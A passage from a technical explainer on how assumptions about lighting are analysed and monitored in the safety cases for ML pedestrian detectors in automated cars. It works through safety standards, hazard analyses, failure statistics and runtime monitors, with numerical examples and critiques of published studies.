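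The figure of 50 metres comes from Gauerhof and colleagues, who derive requirements for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing in daylight. They assume the car is travelling at 60 km/h and that braking slows it by about 20 km/h per second on a damp road, so it stops in three seconds and 25 metres. Recognising pedestrians at 50 metres therefore leaves the car another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h, to decide and react.

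At dusk, the invented car recognises pedestrians at only 30 metres. After the same 1.5 seconds it has 5 metres left, and no car can stop from 60 km/h in that distance. To stop within 30 metres at speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a braking rate *a*, the car needs

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ 30 metres

With *t* = 1.5 seconds and *a* = 5.6 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 42 km/h. Slowing down therefore works at dusk, provided the team has measured how much the recognition distance shrinks. It wouldn't help with a pedestrian whom the classifier never recognises.

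Controllability is the rating most likely to be wrong. An engineer who treats the driver as a backup may give all three cases C2, but a low sun affects both the driver and the camera. The rating also depends on the level of automation. In a Level 3 car, the driver may be reading when the light fades, which would raise dusk from C2 to C3.

### When nothing has broken

The dusk ratings add up to 9, or ASIL C, but ISO 26262 covers only risks from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. At dusk the camera, computer and classifier all work as built, and the risk arises because the classifier needs more light than there is.

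ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard as "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Engineers look for functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in how a system performs even when nothing has broken, and for the triggering conditions that expose them. In the example, the classifier's need for light is the insufficiency and dusk is a triggering condition. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching the system on at night against the manual's instructions.

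A car with a light monitor needs both standards. ISO 21448 covers a classifier that becomes unreliable at dusk, and ISO 26262 covers a broken wire that makes the light sensor report bright sunshine at midnight. The two problems together are especially dangerous because the false reading hides the triggering condition from the monitor.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, written by engineers at Qualcomm, shows how a team can miss a hazard by applying only one safety standard. In its example, a Level 2 car offers hands-off driving on motorways only. On a similar road close to a motorway, the system wrongly locates the car on the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The engineers rate the event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which adds up to 6 and gives QM. A team using only ISO 26262 might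 stop there, but ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk for the same severity and controllability.

The paper says in one place that engineers need this assessment when severity *or* controllability is above zero, and elsewhere that both must be above zero. The second version makes more sense, since an event that injures nobody isn't a safety risk, however hard it is to control. Neither version includes exposure at this stage, so a team can't dismiss the tunnel just because its cars rarely drive through one.

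The team then has to decide how much risk is acceptable. One principle is that the automated function should be at least as good as the system or driver it replaces, and another is that its benefits should outweigh any new risks. Engineers break such a principle down into testable targets. The paper's example is at most one undesired event per million kilometres.

### Analysing the whole system and the single part

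The worked table includes dusk, tunnels and low sun only because somebody thought of them. Safety engineers have more systematic ways to search for such conditions, and what they find depends on where the search starts.

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, engineers start by drawing the whole system, including its controllers (the human driver among them), sensors, brakes and surroundings. They then look for unsafe control actions, derive rules to prevent them and work out scenarios that could cause them. An action can be unsafe because a controller omits it, takes it in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.

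For braking, an omission would be that the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The software might fail to detect the pedestrian because the image is too dark. The engineers also ask why the driver didn't brake. Perhaps the driver saw the pedestrian but assumed that the car had detected them too. This mistaken belief would contribute to the accident, but an analysis of the classifier alone would not find it. The resulting rule might be that the car must not continue to drive itself when the light is below the tested range.

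STPA doesn't determine how often such a scenario will happen or at how many lux the classifier begins to fail. Its scenarios can also be too general. "The camera doesn't see the pedestrian" is correct, but it won't help a test engineer who needs to know that dark coats against dark walls are the problem.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a single part can fail and trace the effects up through the system. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) proposes adding an analysis of "hazard contribution modes", the ways an ML component's output can contribute to a hazard. There are four modes, depending on whether the output is accurate and whether the component performs as its developers expected from validation.

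One of Smith and colleagues' examples is a pedestrian in dark clothing against an equally dark background, in poor visibility. The detector has good average scores, but it misses this pedestrian and the car doesn't brake. Smith and colleagues class this as unexpected performance with error and trace it to conditions that the developers' validation didn't cover.

They also include outputs that are accurate but still hazardous. For instance, a lane-keeping component may correctly locate old lane markings that no longer apply, and steer the car out of its lane. Similarly, in the lighting example, the classifier may correctly label a pedestrian 25 metres away at dusk when the car is going too fast to stop. An FMEA that lists only "wrong label" and "no label" would miss this hazard.

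Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a component's contribution to a hazard often depends on other components, but they leave those interactions out. Their method would therefore miss a driver who trusts the car too much. A team needs both kinds of analysis and can check one against the other. If STPA yields "the car brakes too late" and the analysis of the classifier contains no output that could cause it, one of the two analyses is incomplete.

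### From missed frames to crashes

None of these methods connects a detector's score to a number of crashes. Salay and colleagues developed an argument template for this purpose, called the Integration Safety Case for Perception. It fits between the safety case for the whole vehicle and the test results for one perception component. In simplified notation, the template limits the probability that a perception error causes a crash:

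P(crash) ≤ r + Σ hᵢ × mᵢ × cᵢ

Each *i* is a scenario in which the wrong behaviour would cause a crash, such as approaching a stopped car. The factor *h* is how often the scenario occurs, *m* is the chance of a dangerous pattern of errors during it, and *c* is the chance that this pattern leads to a crash. The term *r* covers everything the hazard analysis missed. Each factor is an upper limit, so the team can treat the total as a budget and divide it among the scenarios.

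Lighting enters through *m*. Salay and colleagues split it by conditions that affect how well the car perceives its surroundings but not how it moves:

m = Σ wⱼ × mⱼ

Here *w* is the share of the scenario's occurrences in condition *j*, and mⱼ is the chance of the dangerous pattern in that condition. For lighting conditions, a team could take the shares from weather records.

In one worked scenario, a car with a lidar detector that processes ten frames per second approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h. Physics calculations and simulation showed that, in the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds (five frames) leads to a crash. The tracking software keeps tracking the stopped car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. The detector therefore has to miss the car in at least 14 of the 55 frames of the approach before a crash is possible.

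Salay and colleagues then used a public data set to count failures to detect the car directly ahead, the only error that matters in this scenario.

| Condition | Test frames | Missed | Upper limit (99% confidence) | Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.001% |
| Crowded scene | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.2% |

About one approach in 10,000 is dangerous when the conditions are weighted by how often they occur. Assuming one approach every 500 metres and a crash after every dangerous pattern gives an upper limit of about one crash per 5,000 kilometres, which would be far too high for a real vehicle. The true rate may be much lower, since 14 scattered misses are often harmless.

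Crowded scenes account for nearly 90% of the total, although the detector missed fewer cars in them. Their upper limit is high mainly because there were only 67 test frames. A condition such as darkness would have the same effect on the result if the team had few dark images.

The data set contains only clear summer days, so the example has no condition for darkness. To illustrate its possible effect, suppose a camera-based detector in the same car misses 20% of frames in the dark. The chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is then about 20%, compared with 0.001% at a miss rate of 6.7%. Tripling the miss rate makes this dangerous pattern about 17,000 times more likely. If one approach in ten takes place in the dark, the total rises about 200-fold.

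The formula also shows that the team can either reduce mⱼ with a better detector or reduce wⱼ to zero by ensuring that the car never relies on the detector in the dark. The second option is the key assumption of good light, and the calculation shows roughly how much the result depends on it.

### What the rest of the car needs from the classifier

Salay and colleagues had to work out the number of tolerable misses for their own car. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a way to compute such a condition automatically. As in the work on perception contracts, the aim is to find the weakest assumption about the neural network that is still enough to keep the system safe.

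The method divides the system into the neural network, M₂, and everything else, M₁, such as the controller and the movement of the vehicle. P is the safety property, for example that the car stops before the crossing if someone is on it. The argument has this form:

1. If the network's outputs satisfy assumption A, then M₁ satisfies P.
2. The network's outputs always satisfy A.
3. Therefore the whole system satisfies P.

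The researchers first check that M₁ is safe with perfect perception, because no assumption about the network could make a faulty controller safe. They then build a model of all the states that M₁ can reach with any sequence of outputs, including an error state in which P fails. Removing the error state and every transition into it leaves only the safe sequences, which make up the assumption A.

As an invented example, suppose a car receives four reports on its way to a crossing, each either "person" or "clear". It brakes at the first "person" and needs the time of two more reports to stop, so it stops in time if either of the first two reports is "person". The weakest assumption that ensures this when someone is crossing is that the first two reports are not both "clear". Requiring every report to be correct would also be safe, but it would rule out detectors that are good enough.

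The second step of the argument is the hard one because it requires a proof about the network, so the researchers instead use A to monitor the network's outputs while the system is running. This works for outputs that are visibly wrong, such as an impossible sequence of positions. But if the classifier reports "clear" twice in the dark, the road may be empty or the pedestrian may be invisible. The outputs are the same in both cases, so a monitor that checks only outputs can't distinguish them.

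The computed assumption also constrains the classifier's outputs, not the lighting. It specifies how well the classifier must perform, and the team must then test under different lighting to show where it performs that well.

### When one cause defeats several safeguards

Salay and colleagues assume in their calculation that misses are independent. They consider this reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car in one frame will probably miss it in every frame. In that extreme case, the chance of a dangerous pattern under normal conditions equals the miss rate for one frame, 6.7%, which is almost 6,000 times the calculated value.

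The same difficulty affects majority voting over a series of frames. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames, independently from frame to frame, it misses the pedestrian in at least three out of five frames only 5.8% of the time. If a pedestrian missed in one frame is always missed in all five, the figure is 20%, the same as without voting.

Salay and colleagues therefore let the calculation vary with the condition. They treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, whereas a car with an awkward reflective surface causes the same error each time. Darkness probably causes both kinds of error. The noise in the image changes with every frame, but a dark coat against a dark wall stays hard to see for as long as the pedestrian stands there.

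Engineers often respond to unreliable parts by installing more than one. For two detectors that each fail with probability *p*, the chance that both fail together is

P(both) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If p is 1 in 10,000 and the failures are unrelated, both fail in 1 case in 100 million. A correlation of just 0.01 raises this to about 1 in a million, a hundred times as often. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes that the correlation has to be extremely low for redundancy to reduce the amount of testing, and gives evidence that simple networks using data from the same sensor don't achieve this. Adding a second network to the same dark image is therefore a weak safeguard, and so is adding a second camera in the same darkness.

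Combining different types of sensors helps, because lidar and radar supply their own signal and nightfall affects them much less than it affects a camera. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that even camera, lidar and radar together may not be dependable, because some problems affect several sensors at once. Software that combines the sensors often assumes that their problems are unrelated. The paper also describes faults in which outside conditions and wear act together, and notes that detectors built to find single faults may miss them. Low sun on a scratched lens would be an example.

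The software can even discard a good measurement. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes a simulated collision between a cyclist and a car running Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Shortly before the crash, the cyclist was 2.9 metres ahead. The radar measured 3.9 metres, while the camera estimated 11.8 metres with low confidence. The rules for combining the two readings produced the result that nothing was ahead, and the car didn't slow down.

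Radar helps in the dark only if the car can act on a radar detection when the camera misses a pedestrian. A team can check this by testing the complete system in each lighting condition and counting the pedestrians for whom it fails to brake. Separate miss rates for the camera and the radar don't show whether the car brakes when only the radar detects someone, even if the team measured both rates at night.

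## How assumptions are checked while the vehicle drives

If the safety case for a classifier assumes good light, the vehicle has to check the light while it drives. Under the University of York's guidance on monitoring autonomous systems, engineers review the assumptions and context in the safety case and monitor those that must hold for the system to be safe and could become invalid during operation. The guidance gives the example of a visual sensor that needs a minimum level of light.

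Note 38 of the 2021 AMLAS guidance suggests using statistics to compare the inputs with the training data, using the measure of confidence that some models supply for their own output, and having a person help to audit the inputs and the environment. These methods check different things, which the note doesn't mention, so a light meter, a comparison with the training data and a confidence score can give different results for the same moment of driving.

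### Light, familiarity and correctness

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they check. They work on software that finds the runway for a landing aircraft, but their three categories also fit cars:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the operating conditions are those the system was designed for. It usually applies fixed rules to measurements, often from extra sensors, so engineers can verify it like conventional software.
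- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that the model is wrong about this particular input. It uses the model's output or the values inside the network.

In the lighting example, these monitors check whether there is enough light, whether the image looks familiar and whether the label is right. The invented cases below show how the results of these checks can differ.

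| Situation | Enough light? | Familiar image? | Correct label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on an open street at noon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dark coat against a dark wall at noon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mud on the lens at noon | Yes | No | No |
| Dusk, slightly below the recorded limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brightly lit shopping street at night | No | No | Yes |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured the mismatch between whether an input is familiar to a network and whether the network handles it correctly. One of their networks, which sorts small pictures into classes such as cats, trucks and ships, labelled 93.7% of the original pictures correctly. When the researchers brightened the pictures by factors of 2, 3 and 4, accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% respectively. The pictures don't stop being familiar at any obvious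 point on this scale.

Suppose a monitor accepts 1,000 original pictures as familiar and rejects 1,000 pictures brightened by a factor of 2. The classifier mislabels 63 of the accepted pictures and 196 of the rejected ones. The monitor therefore catches 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%, but 804 of its 1,000 rejections are unnecessary because the classifier labeled those pictures correctly.

Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect OOD monitor on 27 data sets with two networks each. The monitor did best when the unfamiliar pictures showed kinds of object the network had never learned, since the network can't label those correctly. Even then, the monitor typically missed more than 7% of the errors, because the network also makes mistakes on familiar pictures. They conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by how many errors it catches. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses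 the same standard to study how to set monitors' thresholds.

That standard suits the second row of the table but not the last two. Driving in untested darkness violates the assumption of good light even if the label is correct. A team could replace the light check with an OMS monitor and let the car continue when the monitor rates the label trustworthy. But the team would need evidence that the monitor works in the dark, not just by day.

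### Checking the light

The simplest light monitor compares a sensor reading L with a limit. In practice, engineers use two limits and two waiting times:

1. The car stops relying on the classifier when L has stayed below L_off for w_off seconds.
2. It relies on the classifier again when L has stayed above L_on for w_on seconds, where L_on is higher than L_off.

The model entry for the lighting assumption had a sensor threshold of 3,000 lux. A team might use that threshold as L_off, set L_on to 4,000 lux and choose waits of 2 and 30 seconds. The gap between the limits, which engineers call hysteresis, prevents rapid switching. With a single limit, a passing cloud at dusk could move the reading between 2,950 and 3,050 lux and switch the classifier off and on many times.

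The two-second wait filters out short dips. A car at 30 metres per second passes under a 15-metre-wide bridge in half a second, so the monitor raises no alarm. In a tunnel, the same car travels 60 metres in the dark before the monitor raises an alarm. The wait therefore adds its own assumption that up to two seconds of darkness are harmless. This may be reasonable on a motorway, but it's doubtful in a town where people stand under bridges. The team could add a shorter wait for very low readings.

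The camera's settings provide a second measurement. The average pixel value m depends on the brightness of the scene B, the exposure time t and the gain g, which is the electronic amplification of the signal:

m ≈ k × B × t × g

Here k is a constant for the lens and sensor. The camera adjusts t and g to keep m roughly constant, so the average brightness of the image is a poor measure of the light. Suppose the camera uses an exposure of 1/2,000 of a second and a gain of 1 at noon, and 1/60 of a second and a gain of 8 at dusk. If both images have the same average pixel value, the scene at noon is (2,000/60) × 8 ≈ 267 times as bright as the scene at dusk. A monitor has to read t and g to detect this difference. The formula applies only to raw pixel values, before other software evens out the light levels.

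A low sun needs a separate check. Software can calculate the sun's position from the date, the time and the car's location. If the sun is h degrees above the horizon and a degrees to the side of the camera's direction, the angle θ between the sun and the camera's direction is given by

cos θ = cos h × cos a

for a camera that points horizontally. With h = 10° and a = 20°, θ is about 22°, so the sun may well be in the picture. The formula ignores clouds and buildings, so on its own it would cause many false alarms. Counting the saturated pixels near the sun's calculated position can confirm the glare.

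A blocked lens doesn't change the light or the sun's angle, so software can instead look for areas of the image that stay blurred or identical while the car moves. The US investigation of Tesla's system also concerns the detection of this kind of degraded visibility.

Each of these checks covers one condition, and a team can easily leave one out. The ODD in Dario and colleagues' experiment requires a suitable aircraft position and angle, and clear daylight without fog or rain. But their data set doesn't record weather or light levels, so their ODD monitor checks only the position and angle. They then altered 2,212 test images with brightness changes, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, at three levels each. The position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor couldn't detect any of these changes.

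### Comparing the image with the training data

Dario and colleagues use an OOD monitor for such changes. It follows a simple method:

1. For every training image, software calculates four properties: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
2. It fits a curve to the distribution of each property.
3. The team chooses a cut-off, such as the most extreme 1%, which gives a normal range for each property.
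4. During operation, the monitor calculates the same properties for each new image and flags the image if any of them is outside its range.

Checking several properties increases false alarms. If each of the four ranges leaves out 1% of ordinary images and the properties vary independently, the monitor flags 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9% of ordinary images. At ten images per second, that's a false alarm every two or three seconds. A car would need much wider ranges or a way to combine the results of many images.

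Checking each property separately can also miss an unusual combination. The Mahalanobis distance, one of the scores that Guérin and colleagues tested, takes combinations into account:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The list z contains the image's properties, μ contains their averages in the training data, and the matrix Σ records how much they vary and how they vary together. As an invented example, suppose sharp daytime images tend to be both bright and full of edges, with a correlation of 0.8. Glare then produces an image that is 1.5 standard deviations brighter than average but has 1.5 standard deviations fewer edges. Neither value is unusual by itself, and if the properties were unrelated, d² would be 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. With the correlation, it is

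d² = (1.5² + 2 × 0.8 × 1.5² + 1.5²) / (1 − 0.8²) = 22.5

If both properties follow a bell curve, only 1% of ordinary images have a d² above 9.2, so the monitor flags the glare.

Another option is to measure how well a network can rebuild the image, as SMIRK's autoencoder does. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* adds a way to combine such scores over time. The method first converts each reconstruction error into a p-value, which is roughly the share of ordinary images with an error at least as large. If 10 of 1,000 ordinary images have errors that large, p is about 0.01. It then combines the successive p-values in a running score called a martingale. In one common version, the score M starts at 1, and each new image multiplies it by

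0.5 / √p

An image with p = 0.25 leaves M unchanged, and a more ordinary image reduces it. An image with p = 0.01 multiplies M by 5, so three such images in a row raise it from 1 to 125. If the images were ordinary and independent, the chance of M ever reaching 100 would be at most 1%, however long the drive. But consecutive video frames are far from independent, so a car can't rely on that guarantee.

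### Judging the output in its conditions

Monitors can also estimate how uncertain the model is. Monte Carlo dropout does this by running the network several times on the same image, with a different random selection of its units switched off each time. The monitor then calculates the average of the K scores and their variance:

p̄ = (1/K) Σ pₖ  and  s² = (1/K) Σ (pₖ − p̄)²

If five runs give a pedestrian scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90, the average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.03. Scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9 have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the network's answer depends heavily on which units are active. The repeated runs take time, which is limited in a moving car.

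A small spread doesn't mean the same thing in every condition. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine the spread with information about the car's surroundings. Their example is a car that parks itself and must not hit a pedestrian. The method has five steps:

1. Engineers list what the car must be able to do, such as detecting an obstacle, and which conditions affect each ability.
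2. They start from a hazard and trace its causes through a fault tree, a diagram of the events that lead to it. This links the hazard to measurable conditions, such as illuminance, fog, rain and speed.
3. They divide each condition into bands.
4. They turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram with a probability table for each event given its causes, and add the model's uncertainty and the quality of its data and tests.
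5. During driving, software enters the current conditions and calculates the probability that the detector is reliable.

The last step applies Bayes' theorem, P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e), where q is the claim about the detector and e is what the car has measured. As an invented example, suppose a classifier's labels are correct 98% of the time in good light and 80% of the time in the dark. In both conditions, the spread is small for 90% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones. If the spread is small in good light, the probability that the label is correct is

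(0.98 × 0.90) / (0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.40) = 99.1%

The same calculation gives the other results.

| Spread of the scores | Good light | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 99.1% | 90% |
| Large | 89% | 40% |

A small spread in the dark is therefore about as reassuring as a large one in good light. But the calculation needs the 80% figure for the dark, which a team without dark test images doesn't have. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance let experts supply the initial probabilities and refine them with simulation or operational data. If the experts guess these probabilities, the calculated confidence is also partly a guess.

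The bands also limit which conditions the network can distinguish. In their table, "sunlight" covers everything above about 108 lux, so the network can't distinguish direct summer sun from a gloomy 200 lux. Enforcing a limit of 2,000 lux would require a new band.

They also use simulation data to learn more precise limits, which they print as readable rules. For fast driving in heavy rain, one pair of rules allows fog values up to 2,615 and forbids higher ones. The paper's table defines fog as visibility in metres, so these rules would allow thick fog and forbid clearer air. Either the rules are wrong or the simulator measures fog on another scale. An engineer can notice this inconsistency in a printed rule but would struggle to find it among the parameters of a neural network.

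Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in a driving simulator with changing weather, where it produced a confidence score during the drive. They didn't report how often a low score coincided with a detection error, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the method warns of failures.

### When the detector reports nothing

A monitor that examines only detections can't flag a pedestrian the detector misses. One such monitor, Dario and colleagues' OMS, records the network's internal values for correct detections in the training data and draws boxes around groups of similar values. It then flags any new detection whose values fall outside all the boxes. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving out the training images the network gets wrong slightly improves this kind of monitor, raising the share of errors caught in their tests from 75% to 77%.

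*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes another check of the network's internal values. A monitor looks for the features the network relies on for its answer and discards the answer if they are missing, which can happen even when the network is confident and the image looks normal. This suits landing because an aircraft on its final approach should have a runway in view. The check is less well suited to streets, where the features of a pedestrian are also missing whenever nobody is there.

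A second type of sensor can help reveal pedestrians that the first one misses. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that compares the objects found by a camera system with those found by a lidar system. The monitor uses the car's speed, steering and size to calculate a region of interest around it, and ignores objects that are outside this region or have an outdated timestamp. It then compares the type, distance, width and height of the remaining objects, and reports an inconsistency if an object in one list has no counterpart in the other.

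Comparing the lists of objects that the camera and lidar systems detect could reveal the effect of darkness without measuring the light. If the camera system misses a pedestrian at night and the lidar system finds them, the lists differ. Aslam and colleagues tested the idea in three scenes with a stationary, one-eighth-scale model car.

| Scene | Camera | Lidar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy outside the region of interest | Missed | Found | Consistent |
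| Dummy inside the region | Missed | Found | Inconsistent |
| Traffic light inside the region | Found | Found | Consistent |

All three results were as intended, but three scenes with nothing moving can't show how often the monitor would be wrong on a road. The tests also left out the most dangerous case, in which both systems miss the same pedestrian. The monitor raises no alarm in that case because it counts two empty lists as consistent. The two systems weren't fully separate either, since both used the same type of detector and took their distances from the lidar.

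### A monitor that learns a readable ODD

A software monitor can also learn the conditions in which a detector fails. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained such a monitor for a large YOLOv5 detector, using 6,127 images from BDD100K for training and 2,626 for testing. For each image, the monitor received the weather, the type of road, the time of day, and five measures of brightness, contrast and sharpness. During training, it also received a label showing whether the detector had missed an object.

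The method sorts the images into groups with similar conditions. Each group has a prototype p, its typical combination of conditions. The degree to which new conditions o belong to the group is

membership = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

where ‖o − p‖ is the distance from the prototype and σ measures how widely the group is spread. The membership is 1 at the prototype and 0.5 at a distance of σ. Because conditions can belong to a group partially, the resulting rules are called fuzzy rules. Each rule links a group to reliable or unreliable detection.

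The software found ten groups and linked two of them to unreliable detection: clear nights on city streets with low brightness and contrast, and certain overcast days on city streets. Salvi and colleagues then wrote an ODD in the style of ISO 34503. It allows day, dusk and night on city streets and highways in clear, cloudy or snowy weather, but excludes those two groups. Engineers can read this ODD and question details such as its exclusion of dark city nights by a single set of values (brightness 18.167, contrast 2.18 and clearness 0.12), when a car would need a range. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that one prototype may not represent its group well.

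They also tested the rules as a runtime monitor inside this ODD, which covered 87% of the test images. The table shows the results for the most serious kind of error, missing a stopped car ahead. All figures are percentages of the images.

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Dangerous misses not caught | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
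| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The fuzzy rules caused by far the fewest needless alarms but caught none of the dangerous misses. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also catch none and would cause no needless alarms. Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor increased safety more than the others while keeping the detector available, but these figures don't support the safety claim. They attribute the low gain to the ODD, which had already excluded the unreliable conditions. Yet even inside that ODD, the detector missed at least one object in about 41% of the images.

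The comparison is weak. The 0.50% is only about 11 images. Caught and uncaught dangerous misses should also add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%. The experiment is better evidence that software can produce a readable description of an ODD than that the description makes a car safer.

### Missed violations, false alarms and delay

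A team can describe a monitor's performance with three measures:

- The missed-violation rate is the share of violations for which the monitor raises no alarm.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of checks that raise an alarm although the assumption holds.
- The delay is the time from the start of a violation to the alarm.

Like Dario and colleagues, Salvi and colleagues count the model's errors instead of violations of its operating assumptions. They also score each image separately, so their results can't include a detection delay.

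Even a low false-alarm rate can cause many alarms. Suppose a monitor checks the light once a second with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It then raises

3,600 × 0.001 = 3.6 false alarms an hour

If the light falls below the limit once in ten hours of driving, there are about 36 false alarms for each genuine one. Limiting false alarms to one in 100 hours would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 360,000.

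The usual way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row, but this delays the car's response. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 60 metres during a two-second wait. The acceptable delay depends on what the car does after the alarm, such as slowing down or alerting the driver.

Waiting for a second alarm also filters out fewer false alarms than it would if repeated checks were independent. With independent checks, the chance of two false alarms in succession would be 0.001², which is about one pair every 280 hours at one check a second. But the cause of a false alarm, such as a leaf on the sensor, is usually still there a second later. If half of all false alarms are followed by another, there are 1.8 such pairs an hour, 500 times as many.

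Missed violations tend to repeat too, like a detector's misses in consecutive frames. A monitor that misses the darkness because the car is waiting under a street lamp will probably miss it at every check. Tests should therefore count separate violations rather than repeated readings from one evening. By the rule of three, a team that wants to show a missed-violation rate below 1% needs to test about 300 separate violations, from different evenings, tunnels and roads, without a miss.

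A monitor could avoid the delay by giving a warning before the violation starts. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes Torfah and colleagues' framework for learning monitors that use a sequence of observations to predict whether the car is about to leave its ODD. During training, the framework searches for cases in which the monitor is wrong and uses them to improve it. Cluitmans's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, applies a variation of this framework with decision trees, which are quick to train and produce rules that people can read. Prediction works only if the observations contain some sign of the coming violation. For example, a monitor can predict dusk from falling light, but to predict a tunnel it would need a map or a view of the entrance.

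### When the light sensor and the camera disagree

A light sensor behind the windscreen mostly measures light from the sky, so a limit on its reading is useful only if the team has measured how the reading relates to the light falling on a pedestrian. Even then, the reading may be high when the camera image is poor because the sun is shining into the lens or mud covers the lens but not the sensor.

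The camera's exposure and gain are based on light from the same lens as the image, so they avoid some of these problems. But they usually depend on the brightness of the whole image. If half of the image is bright sky, the camera may use a short exposure that leaves a pedestrian almost black. A monitor can measure the brightness of the road area separately, but this doesn't show how the light varies within that area.

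Using both measurements means trading missed violations against false alarms. Suppose each one misses 5% of violations and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and their mistakes are independent. If the monitor raises an alarm when either measurement is too low, it misses only 0.25% of violations, but false alarms double to about seven an hour. If it requires both to be too low, false alarms almost disappear, but it misses nearly 10% of violations. The first rule is safer, but drivers who have to take over seven times an hour for no reason may stop using the system or ignore its alarms.

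### Monitors that fail in the same darkness

A monitor that learns from data also depends on assumptions. The fuzzy rules of Salvi and colleagues use the weather, road type and time of day that people labelled for each BDD100K image, and a car on the road has no such labels. The time is easy to obtain, but the weather might have to come from another camera-based classifier, which could fail in the same darkness as the detector.

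Reconstruction can also fail on nearly black images, which contain so little detail that a network may rebuild them well even if it has never encountered one. Suppose every pixel has a value of 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network rebuilds it as 0.05. The average squared error is 0.03² = 0.0009, well below the 0.004 at which SMIRK's detector rejects an image. The team has to test the monitor on very dark images to find out whether this happens.

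Retraining the detector can also make a monitor outdated. For example, a monitor may rely on the network's internal values, and the retrained network may represent a pedestrian with quite different values. Salvi and colleagues designed their monitor to keep learning as the detector changes, but the development team needs new evidence that the monitor works after each update to it.

Monitors also need checking, but in practice the chain of monitors can end at a device simple enough to test thoroughly. For example, engineers can compare a light sensor with a calibrated meter over its whole range, and they know how its electronics can fail. The car can also check the sensor's reading against the time and its own position, since a reading of bright sunshine at midnight must be wrong almost anywhere. If the signal is missing or implausible, the car should treat the light as too low.

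### Assumptions nobody recorded

York's method uses the safety case to choose what to monitor, so it can't include a condition the safety case leaves out. For example, if the team recorded only a minimum light level in the safety case, nobody has a reason to install a check for low sun.

Monitors that don't look for a named condition can partly close this gap. An OOD monitor may flag glare because the image has unusually few edges, even if its designers never considered glare, but one that measured only average brightness might accept the same image. A comparison between camera and lidar responds to missed objects, whatever the cause, but fails if both systems miss the pedestrian. Neither monitor would catch every error on familiar images, as the experiments by Guérin and colleagues show.

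These monitors also don't identify which assumption has failed. An alarm at 7:40 on a clear morning could come from glare, frost on the windscreen or an unusual lorry. Someone has to look for a pattern in the recorded images, which is a good use for the human audit that AMLAS suggests. If many of the alarms come from cars driving east soon after sunrise, the team has found the missing assumption about low sun and can add it to the log with its own monitor.

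## What follows when an assumption fails

When a light monitor raises an alarm, the car has seconds to respond. If alarms occur more often than the safety case allows, the manufacturer also has to change the safety case, the car or both.

In Example 43 of AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues describe a car with a daylight-only pedestrian detector. The car hands control back to a human driver when the light drops too low.

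This should work well on an open road on a clear evening. But the handover also relies on the assumptions that the light fades slowly, that somebody in the car is ready to drive, and that this person can see better than the camera.

### Where a handover works badly

Daylight disappears almost at once when a car enters a tunnel. At 130 km/h, the car covers 36 metres a second. If it requests a takeover at the entrance to a 300-metre tunnel and the driver needs eight seconds to take control, the car drives through almost the whole tunnel with a detector that nobody tested in such light.

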